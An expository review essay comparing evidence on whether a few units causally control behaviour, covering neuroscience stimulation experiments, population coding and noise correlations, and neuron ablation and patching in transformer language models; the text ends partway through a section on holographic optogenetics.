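# Whether small sets of units causally control behaviour in brains and trained neural networks

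## What would it mean for a few units to control behaviour?

Brains and artificial neural networks are both made of a very large number of simple units, which are electrically active cells in a brain and numbers computed by a program in a network. Researchers can now change a few chosen units and see what the animal or program does. Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues, in *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, found that trained mice respond when a laser activates about 14 neurons in the whisker area of the cortex. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, reports that a small language model switches its output from English to Chinese when one unit is changed, out of roughly 350,000 of that type.

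Neither result is enough to conclude that a few units control the behaviour. The mice had learned to lick for a reward whenever they noticed the stimulation, so the experiment doesn't show whether those neurons matter when a real object touches a whisker. Similarly, forcing a model into Chinese doesn't show whether the model relies on that unit when somebody writes to it in Chinese. "Control" can mean that a few units can trigger a behaviour, that the behaviour fails without them, or that they carry the information about which behaviour to produce. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for all three.

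### What counts as a unit

In a brain, a unit is one neuron. *Sparse coding* (Foldiak and Endres, 2008) describes mammalian brains as billions of neurons, each capable of its own electrical activity. A neuron adds up the signals it receives from other cells, and when the total passes a threshold it fires a spike, an electrical pulse about a thousandth of a second long. The spike travels down the cell's output fibre and makes the neurons at the far end slightly more or less likely to fire. Spikes from a given cell look much alike, but their number and timing vary.

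In a trained network, a unit is one number that the network computes on the way from input to output, called an activation. Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of a few thousand numbers for each token. The list passes through some dozens of layers, and each layer adds to it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write this running sum, the residual stream, as

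rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

where rᵢ is the list after layer i, aᵢ is the contribution of the layer's attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and mᵢ is the contribution of its feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. After the last layer the network converts the sum into a score for every possible next token.

The units that researchers usually call "neurons" in a transformer are in the feed-forward block, with around ten thousand per layer in the smaller models. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and applies a nonlinear function to get a single activation h. It then multiplies a fixed list of weights v by h and adds the product to the stream. If v begins (0.2, −0.1, …) and h is 3, the neuron adds 0.6 to the first number in the stream and subtracts 0.3 from the second. An experimenter who raises h pushes the stream further along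 v. Every later layer takes the changed stream as input, so one unit can affect everything the model goes on to write.

In a trained neural network, unlike in a brain, an experimenter can read and set every activation exactly and can run the same input again with nothing else changed.

### Sufficiency, necessity and encoding

A set of units is *sufficient* for a behaviour in a given context if changing only that set produces the behaviour while the rest of the system is intact and in a specified state. The set is *necessary* if silencing or removing only that set prevents the behaviour. It *encodes* the behaviour if its activity is enough to tell which behaviour is under way or about to start.

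Some hallway lights have a switch at each end of the hall. When the light is off, flipping either switch turns it on, provided the bulb works and the power is on, so each switch is sufficient in that context. Neither is necessary, because if one jams, the other still works. Neither switch encodes the state of the light either, since "up" on one can go with light or darkness, depending on the position of the other. The supply cable is necessary, because cutting it leaves the hall dark. But the cable is live whether the light is on or off, so it neither turns the light on nor shows whether it is on. If one switch plate also had a pilot lamp that glowed whenever the hall light was on, anyone could read the state of the hall light from it. But removing the pilot lamp would not turn the hall light off, nor would powering it from a battery turn the hall light on.

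Necessity and sufficiency also separate in real brains. Several studies have argued that animals can retrieve a memory without the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, yet activating this region can be enough to cause retrieval. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* concludes that a region that fails a test of necessity is dispensable under specific conditions and may still matter under others. Redundant circuits are one reason, and *Advancements in the Quest to Map, Monitor, and Manipulate Neural Circuitry* warns that they can make a circuit look only sufficient or only necessary. *Consilience in Causation* treats sufficiency and necessity as independent dimensions of any causal relation, each of which comes in degrees. This fits laboratory practice, where a stimulus typically works on only some trials.

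Some biologists would rather stop using the terms "necessary" and "sufficient". Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018) prefer "indispensable" and "inducing", arguing in *"Necessary and sufficient" in biology is not necessarily necessary* that neuroscientists have misapplied a phrase borrowed from formal logic. Anderson and Sternberg (2019) reply in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"* that geneticists have long used the phrase as shorthand for the results of different kinds of experiment, and they seem to be right about usage. Grace Lindsay raises a harder objection in The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study of complex systems*. Activating a brainstem structure may make a mouse cry out, but only if the mouse has working lungs and vocal cords and the circuits in between are in a suitable chemical state, which the experimenter usually has not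 measured. Sufficiency therefore always depends on other conditions, which nobody has fully listed.

Whether something is necessary also depends on which alternatives are allowed. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a locked front door. Using the key is necessary for getting in only if breaking the door down is ruled out.

### What watching cannot settle

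An observer who could only watch the hallway would find that the pilot lamp perfectly predicts whether the light is on, even though the lamp has no effect on the light. They would find no correlation between the light and the supply cable, because the cable never changes, yet the light cannot work without it.

This problem affects many neurons in brain recordings. In the mouse experiment, 46% of the recorded neurons changed their activity with spontaneous licks, and Dalgleish and colleagues could not tell from the recordings whether that activity caused the licking or resulted from it. A stronger correlation would not have helped, because the strength of a correlation alone cannot justify assuming that brain activity causes behaviour and not the reverse, as *Methodological Problems on the Way to Integrative Human Neuroscience* points out.

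A set of units that encodes a behaviour must vary with it, so a correlation is some evidence of encoding but not proof. Bernard (2020) gives the example of a brain region that becomes active whenever a person feels fear. The region might also respond to surprise or pain, so its activity does not show that the person is afraid. A set encodes a behaviour only if an observer can infer the behaviour from the set's activity, across the range of things the animal does. Even if one neuron passes that test, thousands of others may carry the same information.

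In an *intervention*, the experimenter sets a unit's value directly, so that it no longer depends on whatever normally drives the unit. An experimenter who only observes the unit can estimate P(behaviour | unit active), the probability of the behaviour when the unit happens to be active. Intervening allows them to estimate P(behaviour | do(unit active)), the probability of the behaviour when they make the unit active. If a third factor drives both the unit and the behaviour, the first probability can be high while the second is no higher than the behaviour's ordinary rate.

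*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) first selects neurons by correlation, labelling a neuron as specific to a language if its activation rises above zero often enough on text in that language. It then sets the selected neurons to zero and measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting text in each language. Only this second step tests whether the neurons causally affect the model's predictions.

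*Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) tests necessity by ablation, which here means zeroing the weights through which the chosen neurons write into the residual stream. It tests sufficiency by patching, which means copying the neurons' activations from a prompt that evokes the behaviour into a run on a prompt that does not, and checking whether the behaviour appears.

The way of disabling a unit can change the result. Setting a neuron to zero can disrupt a behaviour that doesn't depend on the neuron's normal activity, because later layers may never have received a zero there during training. Arora and colleagues mostly fix neurons at their average over a set of texts instead. They also use a stricter test of sufficiency than usual, in which they hold every feed-forward neuron outside a chosen set at its average and check whether the behaviour survives. For subject–verb agreement (choosing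 "are" after "The parents"), a set of about 200 neurons comes close to perfect. Brain stimulation is a much weaker test of sufficiency because all the other neurons can keep working as usual.

### Few out of how many?

A neural code is the scheme by which patterns of activity represent things or actions, and codes differ in how many neurons take part. In a *local code*, each item has its own neuron or small group of neurons, and these groups don't overlap. Foldiak and Endres compare it to a keyboard without the Shift key, where each key stands for one character. In a *distributed code*, many units each carry a little of the information, and none is decisive alone. At the dense extreme, about half of all neurons are active for any item, and the whole pattern represents the item. A *sparse code* lies between the two, with only a small share of neurons active for each item but overlap between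 the groups.

A hundred on-off neurons can represent at most 100 items if each item has its own neuron (a local code). They can represent about 75 million if exactly five are active at a time, and 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10³⁰, if any pattern is allowed. Under the local code, losing a neuron means permanently losing an item, while a distributed code with some redundancy survives the loss of a few neurons. A handful of units should therefore be decisive under a local code and nearly irrelevant under a dense one.

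Sparse codes are easy to misunderstand because sparseness is a proportion. If 1% of a million neurons are active for each item, the code is sparse, but each item still involves 10,000 neurons. Selectivity is also easy to misread. Researchers have recorded single neurons in people that respond to different pictures of one celebrity and to the written name. Journalists quickly called them "grandmother cells", the nickname for a neuron that stands for one person in a local code. According to *The Value of Failure in Science*, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, who led the recordings, does not believe that they are grandmother cells as originally conceived. If a neuron responds to only one celebrity in the pictures shown, many other neurons may respond to that celebrity too, and the neuron may also respond to people who were not in the pictures.

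The word "few" needs the same care, because it can mean a small number or a small fraction. Mouse barrel cortex, the whisker area, has about 400,000 neurons, so 14 of them make up 0.0035%. They would be 0.7% of the roughly 2,000 neurons in the upper layers of a single barrel, the patch that serves one whisker. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) forces Llama-3.1-8B to answer in a chosen language by changing neurons in the top 1% to 5% of its ranking. The model has 32 layers of 14,336 feed-forward neurons each, about 459,000 in all, so even 1% is nearly 4,600 neurons. Both results involve a small fraction of the system, but the Llama result depends on thousands of units acting together rather than 14.

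### Starting, tipping and shaping an action

Units can also be sufficient to *trigger* a behaviour or only to *bias* a choice. Triggering a behaviour means starting something that would not otherwise have happened at that moment, as when a mouse licks after a laser pulse. Biasing a choice means influencing a decision that the animal is already making. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* describes an experiment in which monkeys sorted sounds into categories while the experimenters passed small currents into auditory cortex. In one area, but not its neighbour, stimulation shifted the monkeys' judgements towards the category that matched the stimulated site's preferred sound frequency. The current only biased a decision that the sound and the training had already set up.

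To *specify* an action is to fix its details: which muscles move, in what order, how hard and how fast. Saying that a few units do this is a far stronger claim than saying they determine whether the action happens. Whether a mouse licks is at most one bit of information. The movement of its tongue takes much more information to describe, and the stimulated touch neurons don't supply it. When Dalgleish and colleagues tested mice across days, detection improved about as much with new neurons as with the same ones, so it hardly mattered which neurons were stimulated. In Liu's similar interpretation of the language result, the neuron selects a mode of operation that the network already has, and the rest of the network composes the Chinese sentences.

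### What to ask of a small set

A claim that a few units control behaviour depends on how many units the experimenters actually changed. In a brain, the number of neurons targeted and the number activated can differ by half or more. In a network, adding a "direction" to the residual stream involves adjusting only one number, its strength, but the direction is a weighted combination that may correspond to thousands of units. The number of other units that change as a result matters just as much. Stimulated neurons excite and suppress their neighbours, and every later layer of a transformer receives the altered residual stream, so a small intervention may have a large effect inside the system.

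A behaviour that appears after stimulation means little unless it is compared with trials without stimulation. A claim about particular neurons also requires applying the same treatment to randomly chosen neurons. Liu drove ten random neurons from the same layer as the language neuron, and none of them switched the language. This is the right control, but with only ten neurons, the 95% confidence interval still allows for up to 28% of such neurons having the effect.

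A claim that a few units control behaviour should also specify the state of the system. The mice had practised with much cruder stimulation of the same area before anyone tested them on a few dozen cells, and a result from trained, alert animals may not hold for naive or drowsy ones. For a language model, the claim should specify the prompt and the particular model.

Side effects can invalidate a result. A transformer rescales the residual stream before each block, which keeps its direction but discards its overall size. If an experimenter activates one neuron strongly enough, the stream points along that neuron's weights whatever the input was, and the output becomes repetitive. Switching neurons off can also disrupt the output. When *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) switched off 1,000 selected neurons in LLaMA3-8B, the model produced gibberish in every language tested, whereas Mistral-7B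 lost only some fluency under the same treatment. A model that can no longer write coherent text will fail a test of any behaviour, so its failure doesn't show which behaviour those neurons served.

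## Why is behaviour thought to depend on codes spread over many neurons?

Neurons in a monkey's motor cortex, a region that helps to control the limbs, respond only loosely to the direction in which the animal reaches. Each neuron has a preferred direction, for which it fires fastest, and its rate falls gradually as the reach turns away from that direction. Apostolos Georgopoulos, who discovered the pattern, described it with a cosine, as Lebedev and Nicolelis (2017) recount in *Brain-Machine Interfaces*:

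f = b + k cos θ

Here f is the firing rate, b is the neuron's average rate over all directions, k is how strongly direction affects it, and θ is the angle between the reach and the preferred direction. Suppose b is 20 spikes per second and k is 10. The neuron fires at 30 for its preferred direction and at 28.7 when the reach is 30 degrees off, and random variation in its firing from one reach to the next can easily hide that difference. A rate of 25 fits every direction 60 degrees from the preferred one, and in three dimensions those directions form a cone. Since monkeys reach much more precisely than this, many neurons together presumably encode the direction.

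### The population vector

Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz (1988), in *Primate Motor Cortex and Free Arm Movements to Visual Targets*, proposed a rule for combining them. They used recordings of 475 neurons from two rhesus monkeys, which reached from a central point towards targets in eight directions. In their scheme each neuron "votes". Its vote is an arrow C along its preferred direction, multiplied by a weight w that depends on how much its firing has changed. The sum of the votes is the population vector:

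P = w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + … + w_N C_N

Neurons with preferred directions to the left and right of the reach are active together, and the sideways parts of their contributions cancel. Georgopoulos and colleagues proved that P points exactly along the movement if three conditions hold: each neuron's tuning is symmetric around its preferred direction, the preferred directions are spread evenly, and b and k are unrelated to preferred direction. With the real neurons, P missed the movement by 14.6 degrees on average. In one plotted example, P already pointed the right way 160 milliseconds before the arm moved.

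They also recalculated P from random samples of 10 to 475 neurons. Its direction varied less between larger samples, and the improvement levelled off at about 150 neurons. They concluded that the population vector is "relatively immune to cell loss", as one would expect if no single neuron were decisive.

*Mental rotation of the neuronal population vector* (1989) describes a harder test, in which a monkey learned to move its arm in a direction 90 degrees counterclockwise from a light. After the light appeared but before the arm moved, the population vector turned gradually from the direction of the light to the direction of the movement. It turned at an average of 732 degrees per second, so the quarter turn took about an eighth of a second. The vector therefore can't simply have reflected a movement already under way.

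These results are good evidence that the population encodes direction, but much weaker evidence that the brain itself adds up votes, because the experimenters did the adding. The result also depended on how they calculated the weights. Georgopoulos and colleagues tried twelve formulas, and the average error ranged from 9.8 to 34.9 degrees. They also recorded the neurons one after another over many days, as Lebedev (2016) points out in *Augmentation of Sensorimotor Functions with Neural Prostheses*. Nobody could tell from such recordings whether the neurons' random fluctuations rose and fell together, and the simulations of trial-to-trial variation treated them as independent.

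### Nicolelis and Lebedev's principles

By about 2000, researchers could record 100 neurons at once and use them to run a brain-machine interface, a device that turns neural activity into the movement of a cursor or robot. In *Principles of neural ensemble physiology underlying the operation of brain-machine interfaces*, Nicolelis and Lebedev (2009) drew general principles from a decade of this work, including *single-neuron insufficiency*, the principle that one neuron carries little information about any given feature of behaviour. In Macmillan's *What Is Thinking?*, Nicolelis compares a lone neuron to one person screaming at a political rally.

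According to the *neuronal mass* principle, a group of neurons must reach a certain size before the accuracy of decoding (inferring the movement from the activity) becomes stable. Beyond that size, adding or removing a few neurons makes little difference. Lebedev and Nicolelis insist that accuracy can still improve past this point. They report that information grows with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so going from 500 neurons to 1,000 adds only as much as going from 50 to 100.

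Their *distributed coding* principle extends the claim across the brain. In *Learning to Control a Brain–Machine Interface for Reaching and Grasping by Primates* (2003), Carmena, Lebedev and colleagues trained monkeys to reach for and grasp virtual objects by controlling a robot arm with their brain activity. The team recorded from five areas in the frontal and parietal cortex, and each area carried some information about the hand's velocity and grip force.

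One neuron can also carry information about several things, which Nicolelis and Lebedev call *multitasking*. Suppose neuron A fires more for rightward reaches and for tight grips, while neuron B fires more for rightward reaches and for loose grips. If only A is recorded, extra spikes could mean either a rightward reach or a tight grip. Adding the two neurons' firing rates isolates the reach, and subtracting B's rate from A's isolates the grip.

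Neuroscientists use the term *mixed selectivity* for responses to combinations of variables. Besides saving neurons, some combinations let a simple readout follow rules that it otherwise could not. For example, an animal might have to go left if a light and a tone are both on or both off, and right if only one is on. Each signal can be written as +1 for on and −1 for off. If one neuron follows the light and another the tone, a weighted sum of their activity, a×light + b×tone, averages zero over the two "left" cases and also over the two "right" cases, so no threshold on that sum can separate left from right. A third neuron that follows light × tone can separate them, because its activity is +1 in both "left" cases and −1 in both "right" cases. A population with many different mixtures lets a simple readout learn many such rules, and Lebedev and Nicolelis cite a review by Stefano Fusi and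 colleagues that makes this argument against highly specialised neurons.

According to the *degeneracy* principle, different groups of neurons can produce the same behaviour. Albantakis, Bernard and colleagues define the term more generally in *The Brain's Best Kept Secret Is Its Degenerate Structure*, as multiple sets of solutions that give very similar performance. Each group may then be sufficient for the behaviour without being necessary, so degeneracy gives no reason to expect that stimulating one group will fail to produce it.

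Despite its name, "single-neuron insufficiency" refers to how much an observer can learn from a neuron, not to what happens when that neuron is stimulated. Lebedev and Nicolelis acknowledge that decoding always relies on correlations and rarely on an established causal relationship.

### Barlow's case for few active neurons

Horace Barlow argued for a sparse code in *Single Units and Sensation* (1972). One of the five "dogmas" in which he summarised his position was that sensory systems represent a stimulus as completely as possible with the fewest active neurons.

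A code can be both complete and economical because the few active neurons can be different ones each time. If exactly five of 100 neurons are active, learning that a particular neuron is active rules out 95% of the possible patterns, compared with only half in a dense code where any pattern can occur. An active neuron in Barlow's scheme is therefore far more informative than one in a dense code, and a later stage needs input from only a few of them.

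In another of his dogmas, Barlow held that behaviour depends on the organised pattern of interactions between cells, so he was not claiming that neurons work alone. He was also writing about sensation, while Georgopoulos and Nicolelis worked mainly on movement, so each side could be right about its own part of the brain. Still, defenders of distributed codes commonly cite the neuron-dropping curve as evidence that information is spread widely.

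### Reading a neuron-dropping curve

To make a neuron-dropping curve, researchers record a group of neurons while an animal moves. They fit a decoder, often a weighted sum of firing rates, to one stretch of the recording and use it to predict the movement in another. They usually measure accuracy as the correlation between predicted and actual movement. They then remove neurons at random until one is left, measuring accuracy at each group size. They average the results over many random removals and plot accuracy against the number of neurons. The curve typically rises steeply and then flattens as the number of neurons increases.

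The curve flattens partly because the score is a correlation, which can't exceed 1. Suppose the random variance in each neuron's rate is nine times the variance due to the movement, and the neurons vary independently. Averaging N of them gives a correlation of 1/√(1 + 9/N), which is 0.32 for one neuron, 0.73 for ten, 0.92 for 50 and 0.99 for 500. The curve looks close to its maximum at 50 neurons, although going from 50 to 500 removes nine-tenths of the remaining noise variance.

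Several groups have reported that neuron-dropping curves flatten at around 50 neurons, and one concluded that larger recordings cannot improve brain-machine interfaces. Lebedev (2014), in *How to read neuron-dropping curves?*, replied with simulations. His laboratory had long argued for large recordings, so he had a stake in the question. When he drew groups from a fixed pool of 50 simulated neurons, their scores bunched together as group size approached 50, which made accuracy appear to have reached its limit. When he drew from a pool of 5,000 with the same statistical properties, the scores were still spread out at 50, and accuracy kept improving up to 500 neurons. The bunching was an artefact, because any two groups of 49 from a pool of 50 share at least 48 neurons and so must perform alike.

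This explains the misleading scatter better than it explains why the average flattens. Over many recordings, random groups of 30 neurons should score the same on average whether they come from a pool of 50 or 5,000. The main limitation of a small pool is that researchers can't test groups larger than the pool itself.

Lebedev's second warning is more damaging to the distributed-code view. He simulated 50 neurons, only one of which carried information, and the average curve still rose gradually. A random group of ten includes the informative neuron 20% of the time and a group of 25 includes it half the time, so larger groups do better on average. With five informative neurons, the chance of including at least one is 69% for a group of ten and 97% for a group of 25. That would produce the steep rise and plateau of a typical curve, even though 90% of the neurons contribute nothing.

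Sakurai (2014), in *Brain-machine interfaces can accelerate clarification of the principal mysteries*, infers that many neurons across motor cortex encode movement, rather than a specific few, because predictions of movement become more accurate as neurons are added. That improvement alone can't support the inference. His observation that small random samples of motor cortex neurons already predict arm movements is better evidence, because most such samples would be useless if only one neuron in 50 were informative. Sakurai cautions that nobody had directly proved that assemblies of cells carry the code.

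Lebedev recommends also plotting each neuron's individual contribution and a ranked curve, which adds the best neurons first. In his simulations, the top 30 to 50 neurons did practically as well as the whole population, even when it had 5,000. So a decoder may need only a few well-chosen neurons even when the information is widely spread. None of these curves shows which neurons the animal's brain relies on. That question also arises separately for interfaces that run on one neuron or on hundreds.

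### What pooling can achieve

Averaging across neurons removes noise only to the extent that they vary independently. If two neurons tend to fire more than usual on the same trials, for reasons unrelated to the movement or stimulus, they have a positive *noise correlation*. Averaging over more such neurons does not remove the noise they share.

Take N similar neurons and two conditions, such as a touch and no touch. Let each neuron's spike count have standard deviation σ, and let its average differ between the conditions by d standard deviations. Adding all the counts gives a difference of Ndσ. The variance of the sum has N terms of σ² from the individual neurons and N(N−1) terms of rσ² from the pairs, where r is the noise correlation between any two neurons. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the sum gives the discriminability of the whole pool:

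d_pool = Ndσ / √(Nσ² + N(N−1)rσ²) = d √(N / (1 + (N−1)r))

If r is zero, discriminability grows with the square root of N and has no upper limit. Otherwise it can't rise above d/√r however many neurons join the pool. With d = 0.1, the formula gives:

| Neurons | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| Upper limit | none | 1.0 | 0.32 |

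If the noise follows a bell curve and the two conditions are equally common, an observer using one of these neurons would guess the condition correctly 52% of the time. Pooling 1,000 such neurons raises accuracy to 94% at r = 0, 68% at r = 0.01 and only 56% at r = 0.1. A correlation too small to notice in a pair of neurons can therefore remove most of the benefit of a large population, so a dropping curve can flatten because of a real limit on accuracy.

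The limit applies to a plain sum of similar neurons, and a better readout can avoid some of it. Lebedev notes that neurons with almost no tuning can improve decoding if they share the noise, because the decoder can estimate the noise from them and subtract it. The population vector already removes some shared noise, because if every neuron fires a little more than usual, the extra contributions point in all directions and largely cancel.

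### Can a few neurons move a distributed readout?

Now consider a readout that simply adds up the spikes of 1,000 neurons and gives each the same weight. No readout could be less selective about its neurons. Let each neuron's count have a standard deviation of one spike, and suppose a laser adds 5 spikes to each of 14 neurons. These numbers are an illustration and don't come from a measured circuit. The sum rises by 70 spikes, and the size of that shift relative to the noise depends on r:

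| Noise correlation | Standard deviation of the sum | Shift in standard deviations | Response rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 32 spikes | 2.2 | 72% |
| 0.01 | 105 spikes | 0.67 | 16% |
| 0.1 | 318 spikes | 0.22 | 8% |

The last column assumes that the animal responds whenever the sum passes a threshold, set so that it responds on 5% of trials without stimulation. Stimulating 14 of the 1,000 neurons would trigger a response on most trials if the noise were independent across neurons, but would hardly change how often the animal responds if the noise had a correlation of 0.1.

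But at r = 0.1 the natural signal would hardly make a difference either. With d = 0.1, each neuron's count changes by a tenth of a spike between the two natural conditions, so the sum of 1,000 counts changes by 100 spikes. Stimulating the 14 neurons adds 70% as many. The same noise obscures both changes, so this comparison holds whatever the correlation. A readout that can detect the natural signal will often respond to the stimulation too. The rally comparison leaves out the fact that an experimenter can make a few neurons fire far more strongly than they normally would.

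A small set of neurons can therefore change a readout in which every neuron counts equally, so showing that a few neurons are sufficient to change behaviour neither refutes a distributed code nor favours Barlow's. To distinguish the two, experimenters would have to test whether informative neurons influence behaviour more than uninformative ones driven equally hard.

Stimulation can influence the population vector in the same way. In a population of 475 neurons tuned as in the earlier example (k = 10), with evenly spread preferred directions, the vector is about 1,580 units long. Adding 50 spikes per second to each of 14 neurons that all prefer a direction at right angles to the reach adds 700 units sideways, which turns the vector by about 24 degrees. This biases the direction, but the other neurons still supply most of the movement. If the 14 neurons preferred random directions, most of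 their added effect would cancel out.

The effect of a few neurons on a sum also depends on how many others it includes. Over the roughly 400,000 neurons of mouse barrel cortex, the same 70 spikes would shift the sum by only 0.11 standard deviations, even with independent noise. The calculation also assumes that the other neurons' firing does not change. Lebedev and Nicolelis's *conservation of firing* principle holds that when some neurons fire more, others fire less, keeping the total constant. If this compensation were complete and immediate, an unweighted sum would not change, and stimulation could work only through a readout that gave neurons different weights.

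Silencing the 14 neurons in the 1,000-neuron example would reduce the natural difference between conditions from 100 spikes to 98.6. The readout would work almost as well without them, even though activating them can be enough to trigger the response.

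## How few neurons must be stimulated before an animal responds?

In 1990, Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome had monkeys report the direction in which dots were moving. On some trials they passed a weak current through an electrode in area MT, a region of visual cortex where neurons respond to motion and neighbouring neurons tend to have the same preferred direction. With the current on, the monkeys more often chose the preferred direction of the neurons near the electrode. Distraction or surprise can't explain this bias, because it followed the preferred direction at each site. Dalgleish and colleagues count this among the classic experiments that tied cortical activity directly to decisions.

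Nobody knows how many neurons the current activated in Salzman, Britten and Newsome's experiment. Microstimulation passes a small current through an electrode in the brain, which excites cells near the tip and also fibres running past it, whose cell bodies may be some distance away. Knauer and Stüttgen (2019), in *Assessing the Impact of Single-Cell Stimulation on Local Networks*, point out that the experimenter can't tell how many cells fired, how many spikes they fired or which types they were. Salzman, Britten and Newsome therefore showed that activity in a small patch of cortex is sufficient to bias a judgement, but not how few neurons would be enough.

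### One neuron at a time

The most direct way to find the number is to stimulate one neuron. An experimenter can seal a fine glass pipette onto a cell and pass current into it. In juxtacellular stimulation, the experimenter instead rests the pipette against the outside of the cell and makes it fire from there. In Knauer and Stüttgen's recordings from anaesthetised rats, juxtacellular pulses of about five billionths of an ampere raised the average neuron's firing rate from 3 to 24 spikes per second.

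Michael Brecht and colleagues used the sealed pipette in 2004 to stimulate single neurons in the deep layers of the rat's whisker motor cortex. Brecht (2009) reports in *What a single neuron contributes to perception and behaviour* that one neuron could set off a long sequence of small, slow movements in several whiskers. The number of spikes mainly affected how soon the movement began, while their frequency determined its size and direction.

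Brecht's group also stimulated cells in the facial nucleus, a cluster of motor neurons in the brainstem that connect directly to the whisker muscles. Each spike there caused a brief twitch after a fixed delay, usually in a single whisker, which is roughly what one would expect from a direct connection. The result in the cortex is more surprising because a cortical neuron's signal has to pass through other cells before it reaches the muscle.

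Arthur Houweling and Brecht then tested whether a rat could notice activity in a single sensory neuron. They trained rats to lick in response to microstimulation of barrel cortex and gradually reduced the current. They mixed these trials with trials in which they made one neuron fire about 14 spikes, and with catch trials without stimulation. The rats licked more often when the neuron fired than on catch trials, but stimulating the neuron added a response on only about 5% of trials.

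An effect of that size is hard to establish for any one cell. If a rat licks on 10% of catch trials, an experimenter would need nearly 700 trials of each kind to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise to 15%. Knauer and Stüttgen explain that the single-cell studies computed their statistics across cells because experimenters can run only a small number of trials per cell in a behaving animal. The 5% is an average over neurons that differed greatly. The experimenters inferred each cell's type from the way it fired. Cells that were probably excitatory had weak effects, while those that were probably inhibitory, which make other neurons less likely to fire, had stronger and more variable effects.

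More spikes did not reliably produce more responses. According to *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector*, the chance of a response hardly depended on the duration or strength of a constant stimulus, but depended strongly on whether the stimulation was regular or irregular. The model reproduces this with a readout that reacts to changes in network activity rather than its level. Making a constant pulse longer adds little change after its start, whereas irregular stimulation keeps the activity changing. If the brain does something similar, the number of neurons and spikes only partly determines how noticeable stimulation is.

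In *Behavioral detectability of single-cell stimulation in the ventral posterior medial nucleus*, Voigt, Brecht and Houweling (2008) repeated the detection experiment in the thalamus, which relays touch signals from the whiskers to the cortex. All their rats learned to report microstimulation of 2 to 5 microamperes. When the team then added an average of 17.8 spikes to single neurons near the same site, the rats responded no more often than on catch trials.

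About 250 thalamic neurons represent each large whisker, compared with about 10,000 in the matching column of cortex, so one thalamic neuron is a forty times larger share of its group. If a neuron's effect depended only on that share, stimulating one thalamic neuron should have affected behaviour more than stimulating one cortical neuron, which is the opposite of the result. Voigt and colleagues infer that the thalamus uses a more distributed code. That is possible, but their experiment tested whether one neuron is sufficient to cause a response, and the thalamic neurons' signals may have had less effect on the cells that receive them.

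The rats in these detection experiments had to detect artificial activity. Tanke, Borst and Houweling (2018), in *Single-Cell Stimulation in Barrel Cortex Influences Psychophysical Detection Performance*, instead had rats detect a real whisker touch, faint enough that they often missed it, and stimulated one neuron to see whether detection changed. Stimulating a fast-spiking neuron, probably an inhibitory one, made the rats detect more touches. Stimulating an excitatory neuron usually made no difference, except that a few cells in the deep layers that responded strongly to whisker touches had an unexpectedly large effect. Stimulation did not raise the rate of false alarms, so it improved detection without making the rats more likely to respond in general.

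Tanke and colleagues conclude that whatever reads out barrel cortex gives extra weight to interneurons (local, mostly inhibitory cells) and to the deep neurons most sensitive to touch. Neurons that carried more information about the touch also had more influence on the response, which is some evidence against a readout that counts every neuron equally. However, this evidence comes from a small subset of cells.

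### Aiming light at chosen neurons

A pipette can stimulate one neuron, or at most a few. To stimulate larger groups, researchers use optogenetics, in which they genetically modify neurons to produce an opsin, a light-sensitive protein. The opsins in these experiments are channels in the cell's membrane that open when light strikes them, letting in a current that makes the neuron fire.

Daniel Huber and colleagues used this method in 2008 to estimate how many neurons in the upper layers of barrel cortex must fire for a mouse to detect the activity. Dalgleish and colleagues report the threshold as about 60 neurons firing about 300 spikes in total, or five each. Huber's team lit the cortex diffusely, so every neuron with the opsin received some light, but many received too little to fire. The team could estimate the number of active neurons only by examining the brain tissue afterwards, and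 they warned that this estimate might have a significant margin of error.

Holographic optogenetics lets experimenters choose which neurons to stimulate. It uses two-photon excitation, in which an opsin molecule responds only if it absorbs two infrared photons almost at once. The chance of this rises with the square of the light's intensity, so where the beam is a tenth as intense as at its focus, excitation falls to a hundredth. A focused beam can therefore pass through many neurons on its way into the brain and activate only those near its focal point.

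To stimulate several neurons at once, experimenters pass the beam through a liquid-crystal device, or reflect it off one, that delays the light by a different amount at each point across the beam's width. The delayed waves reinforce and cancel one another to form a hologram, a three-dimensional pattern of bright spots with one spot on each target neuron. In the most common version, mirrors then move every spot in a small spiral so that it covers the whole cell body. The neurons also produce a protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters an active cell, so experimenters can use the same microscope to see which neurons respond. *Technical development of two-photon optogenetic stimulation and its potential application* (Hira and Isomura, 2026) describes this combination as the most widely used approach.

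Laser targeting is good but imperfect. In one experiment that Hira and Isomura describe, researchers targeted about 50 cells in mouse visual cortex and activated 78% of them, along with some untargeted cells within about 20 micrometres. In *Fast photostimulus optimization for holographic control of neural ensemble activity in vivo*, Triplett, Bäumler and colleagues (2025) address these accidental activations by measuring how each neuron responds to light aimed beside it, then using a computer to shift the laser spots to avoid activating untargeted neighbours. Without such a correction, the laser can drive more or fewer neurons than it targets.

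### Two neurons that start a larger group

James Marshel and colleagues applied holographic stimulation to mouse visual cortex in 2019. They recorded which neurons became active when a mouse saw an image, and later used a laser to replay the same spatial pattern, which changed how accurately the mice performed a visual task. According to Hira and Isomura, the laser targeted between several dozen and about 100 neurons at once. Marshel's team also compared layers, and Dalgleish and colleagues cite this comparison as confirmation that neurons in layer 5, which sends much of the cortex's output, drive behaviour more reliably than those in the upper layers.

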